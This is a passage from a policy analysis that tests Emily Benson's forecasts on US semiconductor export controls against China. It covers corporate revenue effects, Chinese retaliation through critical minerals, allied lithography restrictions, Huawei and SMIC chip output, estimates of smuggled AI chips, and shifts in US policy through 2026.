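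The realignment may have started later. KLA's Chinese revenue was about $830 million in the first quarter of 2026, close to the roughly $840 million it earned there in the quarter before the October 2022 rules. Its total revenue had meanwhile grown by about a third, to $3.66 billion in the quarter to June 2026, mainly because of demand for AI. Quartr's *KLA (KLAC) Q4 2026 earnings summary* gives a forecast of just over $150 billion for the world wafer equipment market in 2026, compared with about $90 billion in 2022. This is close to the outcome Allen and Benson hoped for, but it came more from an investment boom than from the coordination between allies they described.

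KLA might have sold even more without the controls, so its growth doesn't prove that they cost little. Estimating their cost requires a comparison with similar companies that the controls did not affect.

### The New York Fed study

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, made such a comparison for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They recorded when BIS added Chinese organisations to the Entity List and two similar lists, and used a database of supply relationships to identify those organisations' American suppliers. They compared these suppliers with other American firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, from three years before a listing to three years after.

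The suppliers dropped more of their Chinese customers, including some that BIS had not listed, and took on fewer new ones. They did not replace the lost customers with others in the United States or allied countries within three years. Their revenue, profitability and employment fell relative to the comparison firms, and banks tightened lending to them. Their capital spending did not fall significantly.

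The share-price estimate covers 250 listings affecting 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. It compares how each supplier's shares moved around the announcement with how they would normally have moved, given the wider market. The shares fell by about 2.5% more than expected, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier, or about $130 billion in total.

These results support Benson's view that export controls hurt the companies whose technology they protect. They also suggest that realignment is not easy, since the suppliers did not find replacement customers. Capital spending did not change, which gives less support to the argument that lost revenue soon reduces investment, although capital spending does not measure research.

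The study's figures, the 2.5% fall and the $130 billion, come from many separate listings over twelve years. Gupta and colleagues wrongly present them as the market's reaction to the announcement of 7 October 2022. The study does not estimate the cost of the October 2022 rules, which cover a whole country and could have a different effect. As a more direct measure of the rules' effect, Gupta and colleagues report that an index of the 30 largest US-listed chip companies fell 8% after the October 2022 announcement and 3% after the 2023 update, and later recovered.

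### Chinese retaliation

China's responses could also cost US companies money. In May 2023 it banned Micron's memory chips from critical infrastructure, and in July it required licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making semiconductors. Benson and Mouradian report that China had over 86% of the world's production capacity for low-purity gallium and over 67% for refined germanium.

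The worldwide slump in memory chips explains the 49% fall in Micron's revenue in its 2023 fiscal year better than the ban does, though Gupta and colleagues think the ban probably contributed. The ban can't have been the main cause, because Micron made only about 20% of its sales in China and the ban covered only some customers. Even losing all its sales in China would explain less than half of the fall.

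In her October 2023 commentary, Benson judged that China's gallium and germanium licences had "proven to function mostly as a warning shot", because Beijing intended to approve exports unless they directly harmed its national security. A month earlier, she and Mouradian had written that other countries could expand production of both metals fairly easily. Benson also thought China was unlikely to respond in kind to the 2023 update, because US officials had briefed their Chinese counterparts in advance and China's weak economy made it risky to frighten off investors. But she was almost certain that China would react in some way.

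China restricted exports of graphite, a battery material, that same month. According to Luck and Gray's *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*, by early 2025 China had aimed controls on gallium, germanium and antimony specifically at the United States. It had also introduced licensing for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium.

Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, gave China much more leverage. Kate Koren and colleagues describe the sequence in the 2026 CSIS report on the export control arms race:

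- In April 2025, China put several rare earths under control in response to President Trump's tariffs. In mid-May, after the Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it stopped rare earth exports to all countries.
- In June, China agreed to issue licences again. In return, the United States lifted its latest controls and allowed licensed exports of Nvidia's H20.
- In late September, the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. Two weeks later, China announced rare earth controls that also covered foreign goods containing Chinese material, much as the foreign direct product rule does for American technology. Both sides then suspended these measures for a year.
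- In January 2026, China imposed controls on Japan. Its rare earth shipments there fell by 78% in the first two months.

"Warning shot" was a fair description of the 2023 licences, and it implies that worse could follow. Benson's reasons for expecting restraint did not last. China's weak economy did not stop Beijing from cutting off exports to the whole world, and Washington would have had less reason to bargain if other countries could have replaced Chinese rare earths quickly. Tariffs set off the 2025 escalation, so the chip controls were not its only cause, but disputes over export controls drove two of the later rounds.

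Benson counted Chinese retaliation mainly as a cost to companies such as Micron, but by 2026 it was also limiting US policy. Koren and colleagues report that since the October 2025 talks in Busan, Washington has effectively paused all export control actions that could affect China.

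## Did Benson expect the controls to slow China, and has that held up?

Benson thought the controls could slow China, but only if the allies that make chipmaking tools joined in and China remained unable to make 7-nanometre chips efficiently and in large numbers. Her main writings on the subject contain no estimate of how much computing power China would lose.

### Why the Netherlands and Japan mattered

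In January 2023, Benson wrote that the controls were unlikely to succeed in the long run without countries such as the Netherlands and Japan. She also passed on a warning from industry that the controls might lose all effect within a year and a half. She was much more confident in her March report with Allen for CSIS. The Dutch and Japanese governments had agreed in late January to join, and Allen and Benson wrote that the deal had "bought years of time".

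They reasoned that Dutch and Japanese firms had related skills but little incentive to compete in the several kinds of chipmaking tool that American firms dominated. Competing would have meant spending billions of dollars on research, perhaps tens of billions, to win a small and unprofitable share of the market. The October 2022 rules changed this by removing the American firms from China. A Dutch or Japanese firm with the Chinese market to itself might have found the research worth paying for, and could later have used its new products to challenge American firms elsewhere.

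Allen and Benson thought China would probably need decades to replace the American tools on its own, but "as little as a year or two" with Dutch or Japanese help. They give no timetable for any particular tool, and the lower figure is hard to reconcile with their own point about research costs, because a product line that takes billions of dollars to develop is unlikely to be ready in a year. Their claim that foreign help would speed up the work is more convincing than their numbers. Nobody can check the industry's 18-month warning either, because the allies joined the controls within four months.

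### Working out what the deal covered

The three governments kept the terms secret, so Allen and Benson had to infer them. Their sources confirmed that the deal prevented backfilling, in which foreign suppliers take the sales that American firms have given up, and that it restricted advanced lithography machines. It was still unclear which machines counted as advanced.

They ranked five types. The most advanced was EUV, followed by argon fluoride immersion, argon fluoride dry, krypton fluoride and i-line. The two ends were easy. The Dutch government already refused licences for EUV machines, and i-line dates from the 1980s and is no use for advanced chips. Two clues pointed to a line just below immersion:

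- In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended that the three countries presumptively refuse licences for EUV and argon fluoride immersion machines. The aim was to hold China back at 16 nanometres and below, which is also where the October 2022 rules set their limit for logic chips.
- Dutch controls followed the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on which goods to control. Its list covers lithography machines whose light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, and both argon fluoride types use exactly 193. A second criterion, on the smallest feature a machine can print, also caught only EUV. The Dutch already controlled EUV, so a new deal had to go beyond the list, and Russia could veto any change to it.

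They were right that the deal went beyond EUV and partly right about immersion. The Dutch rules of mid-2023 covered only the more precise immersion machines, which explains the mismatch with US limits that Benson noticed in October. The gap still matters. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) describes a bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, that would ban exports of all ASML's immersion machines to China, so the existing rules presumably still allow some.

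The controls worked less well in Taiwan than Allen and Benson expected. They counted Taiwan among the three partners the policy most needed, because it had promised to help enforce the foreign direct product rule. But Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2023 and 2024. The orders came from a disguised customer, so TSMC could fill them even if Taiwan's government sincerely supported the controls.

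### A proposal for a permanent regime

Allen and Benson questioned whether agreements like the trilateral deal belonged in the Wassenaar Arrangement, because Russia could block changes to its control list. In *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, Benson and Mouradian compared five options and proposed an "Economic and Technology Security Regime" whose members would coordinate export controls, foreign investment screening, supply chains and industrial strategy.

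The breadth is meant to help win allies' support. Benson had argued in January 2023 that allies would want concessions for giving up sales to China. A regime that also covers industrial policy can offer them more than one that only imposes restrictions, but it also gives them more to disagree about.

Critics doubted that enough countries would join a new US-led export control regime. An article in China-US Focus argued that such a regime would probably have neither the broad support nor the severity of COCOM, its Cold War predecessor, because China's economy is tied so closely to those of US allies. CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime* observed that decoupling from China did not appeal to everyone in Europe and Asia. Tobin, a former National Security Council official quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2022), preferred smaller groups of countries, chosen separately for each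 technology.

The trilateral deal supports Tobin's argument, since three governments reached it quickly and in private. Benson and Mouradian conceded that every option had "conspicuous drawbacks". By October 2025, Benson saw "a growing absence of consensus on what is worth controlling" and said Washington now preferred one-on-one deals in which it could extract more from its partners.

### The 7-nanometre test

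In late August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. Allen and Benson had written in March that using older lithography machines to make advanced chips in commercially relevant quantities would be extremely difficult. SMIC made the chip without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography by exposing the same layer several times, which prints finer patterns but takes longer and creates more chances for error.

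In her October 2023 CSIS commentary, Benson wrote that it was still an open question whether China could make 7-nanometre chips efficiently and at scale. If it could, she argued, the controls would inevitably do less to restrain that production. If it couldn't, the updated rules would keep making the chips slower and more expensive to produce.

The argument leaves open which outcome will occur, but it gives a useful test, because a single working phone chip is little evidence of cost or volume. Benson also raised the worry that controls speed up indigenisation, China's effort to replace foreign technology with its own. She noted that this effort began long before the Biden administration, which makes it hard to tell how much the controls added.

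### What SMIC and Huawei can make

SMIC has kept improving. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports on a teardown of a newer Huawei phone chip, made with the third version of SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process. The chip packs transistors more densely than before but is still much less efficient than foreign rivals.

The best figures on AI chips come from *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI converts different chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated computing power.

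| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Transistors per square millimetre, best process in use | 113 million (SMIC) | 224 million (TSMC) |

Huawei is therefore producing a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026 but less than 4% as much computing power. Even its 2025 output was more than China could have produced alone. A teardown of that year's leading Ascend chip found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

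Yields, the share of usable chips on each wafer, are harder to establish. Epoch AI infers a yield problem from Huawei's move to smaller dies. The 2025 chip used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 2026 chip, which depends much more on SMIC, uses two of about 400. Smaller dies waste less silicon when defects are common. At a hypothetical rate of one defect per five square centimetres, a standard formula gives a yield of about 26% for the larger die and 45% for the smaller, so a manufacturer with an immature process would accept a smaller die.

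China is also short of chip manufacturing capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this shortage a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design.

China makes 7-nanometre chips in substantial numbers but not efficiently, which is closer to the second outcome in Benson's test. Her test did not include high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI considers the tightest limit in 2026. AI chips need this stacked memory next to the processor to supply it with data, and the United States restricted its export in December 2024. If Huawei uses only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

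### Smuggling and China's share of the world's AI chips

Chips made in China are only part of what Chinese companies can use. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or chips rented abroad.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world total and a third of China's. The researchers combined two estimates. One started from indictments and press investigations, which together allege almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, and scaled the total up for undetected cases. It depends heavily on the detection rate, which the researchers put between 10% and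 80%. The other multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each was likely to sell.

Adding the 3% to the 5% gives China about 8%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar share based on customs records and production data: about 10% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 ended up in China, and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents for China, including rented access to Western data centres.

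On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. McGuire notes that Huang gave senators no figure for the chips that had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company at the centre of the inquiry.

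If Megaspeed was a Chinese shell company, the ownership test in the 2023 update failed in the most foreseeable way. According to McGuire, a newly formed Singapore owner took over the company three weeks after the US government tightened the rules. Megaspeed then bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without a licence, because on paper it wasn't Chinese. Investigators have not yet established how many of the chips reached China or what Nvidia knew.

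### Chinese models are close behind

The shortage of chips has not kept Chinese AI models far behind. The website *US vs China* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The index came out before the newest models, and the gap can be larger on difficult work than in test scores. Still, if the controls were meant to degrade China's AI capabilities, this is the least encouraging evidence for them.

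Computing power also determines how many people a company can serve and how many experiments it can run. McGuire reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has repeatedly said its biggest constraint is access to computing power. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A lack of chips could help explain the gap, but so could lower prices.

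### Do the controls work or backfire?

McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes a strong case that the controls work. He compared the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025 and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, a gap that would grow to seventeen times by 2027. Huawei planned to make up for its weaker chips by making more of them. McGuire assumed it would make two million in 2026, more than Epoch AI later estimated, and calculated that this would still give it only 4% of Nvidia's computing power. He attributes the shortfall to the restrictions on chipmaking tools, which have kept SMIC at 7 nanometres.

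The comparison with Nvidia shows that China is behind, but not how much of the gap the controls caused, because China was already well behind before 2022. Better evidence is that SMIC lacks EUV machines and Huawei lacks advanced memory, which foreign companies make and would probably have sold to them.

The argument that the controls backfire is that they have given Chinese suppliers the customers and money they need to improve, and that American firms will not get the Chinese market back. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, writes that US sanctions have given SMIC a captive market. The chipmaker's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 36% higher than a year earlier, its profit had nearly tripled, and its factories were running at 94% of capacity. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI computing power, at least on paper. The Chinese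 state newspaper Global Times, in Ma's *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026), quotes industry observers who call the move to domestic chips irreversible, whatever Washington does.

SMIC's profits support the backfire argument less than they appear to. Ma reports that the growth in AI-related demand included power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which don't generally need a 7-nanometre process. Beijing also helped create the captive market by restricting imports of Nvidia's H20 after Washington had allowed them. The backfire argument is stronger for the 2030s than for 2026, because Chinese firms can gain experience while still being short of chips.

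CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* takes a position between the two. It argues that the controls can at best slow and disrupt China's efforts, and that even that requires preventing large-scale smuggling and keeping Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. The evidence so far suggests that the controls have failed to prevent large-scale smuggling but have partly succeeded against Huawei and SMIC.

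### Washington's change of course

US policy became less predictable after 2024. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for Nvidia's H20, and in July it relented. On 8 December 2025 it said it would approve sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. McGuire calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could otherwise produce before 2028 or 2029.

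The permission came with conditions, including independent laboratory tests and caps on shipments. Forkast reports that since January 2026 BIS has reviewed applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, more than four times the 2023 limit of 4,800. Forkast judges that the conditions have made China commercially unworkable for Nvidia's most advanced hardware, and Epoch AI wrote in April that the effect on legal shipments was uncertain. McGuire's scenario of three million may have been far too high.

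In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence for advanced chips they use to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule addresses the cloud gap that Benson listed as unsolved three years earlier. It also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. McGuire expects Congress to pass a measure by the end of the year that would bar sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

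### Benson's forecasts of October 2025

When Benson spoke to Institut Montaigne on 27 October 2025, the easing so far covered the H20, and the H200 decision was six weeks away. She attributed the change partly to domestic politics, saying Americans were focused on other issues, so the White House faced less pressure to be tough on China. She also pointed to BIS's staff shortage and the two presidents' wish to calm relations before a summit.

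Benson thought a short-term economic détente was "quite likely", and she was right. Within days the United States and China suspended their latest measures for a year, and the H200 decision followed.

Benson also listed events that could make Washington tougher again: a major Chinese cyberattack, harsher Chinese export restrictions, a Chinese technological breakthrough with military consequences, or new Chinese measures against American companies. She did not list a scandal over smuggled chips at an American company, which seems to have mattered most in November 2026. Morrison Foerster says the new rule came amid worldwide attention to chip diversion and the prospect of intense scrutiny from Congress. The domestic pressure that Benson had seen fade had returned. In the opening statements in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026),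 the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat both demand that advanced chips be kept from China.

She was more accurate about the form future rules would take. She expected Washington to write more rules that apply in other countries, often with immediate effect and little regard for whether foreign partners could implement them. The November rule applies to data centres in third countries and took effect on 19 November, the day it was published and three days after BIS released the text for public inspection.

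Benson had also said that politicians were taking over decisions that technical staff used to make. BIS (2026) confirmed this when it announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Benson had taken the agency's thin staffing as a sign of little room for a major policy change. But other parts of the government could write the rule themselves, although BIS still has to process the licences.
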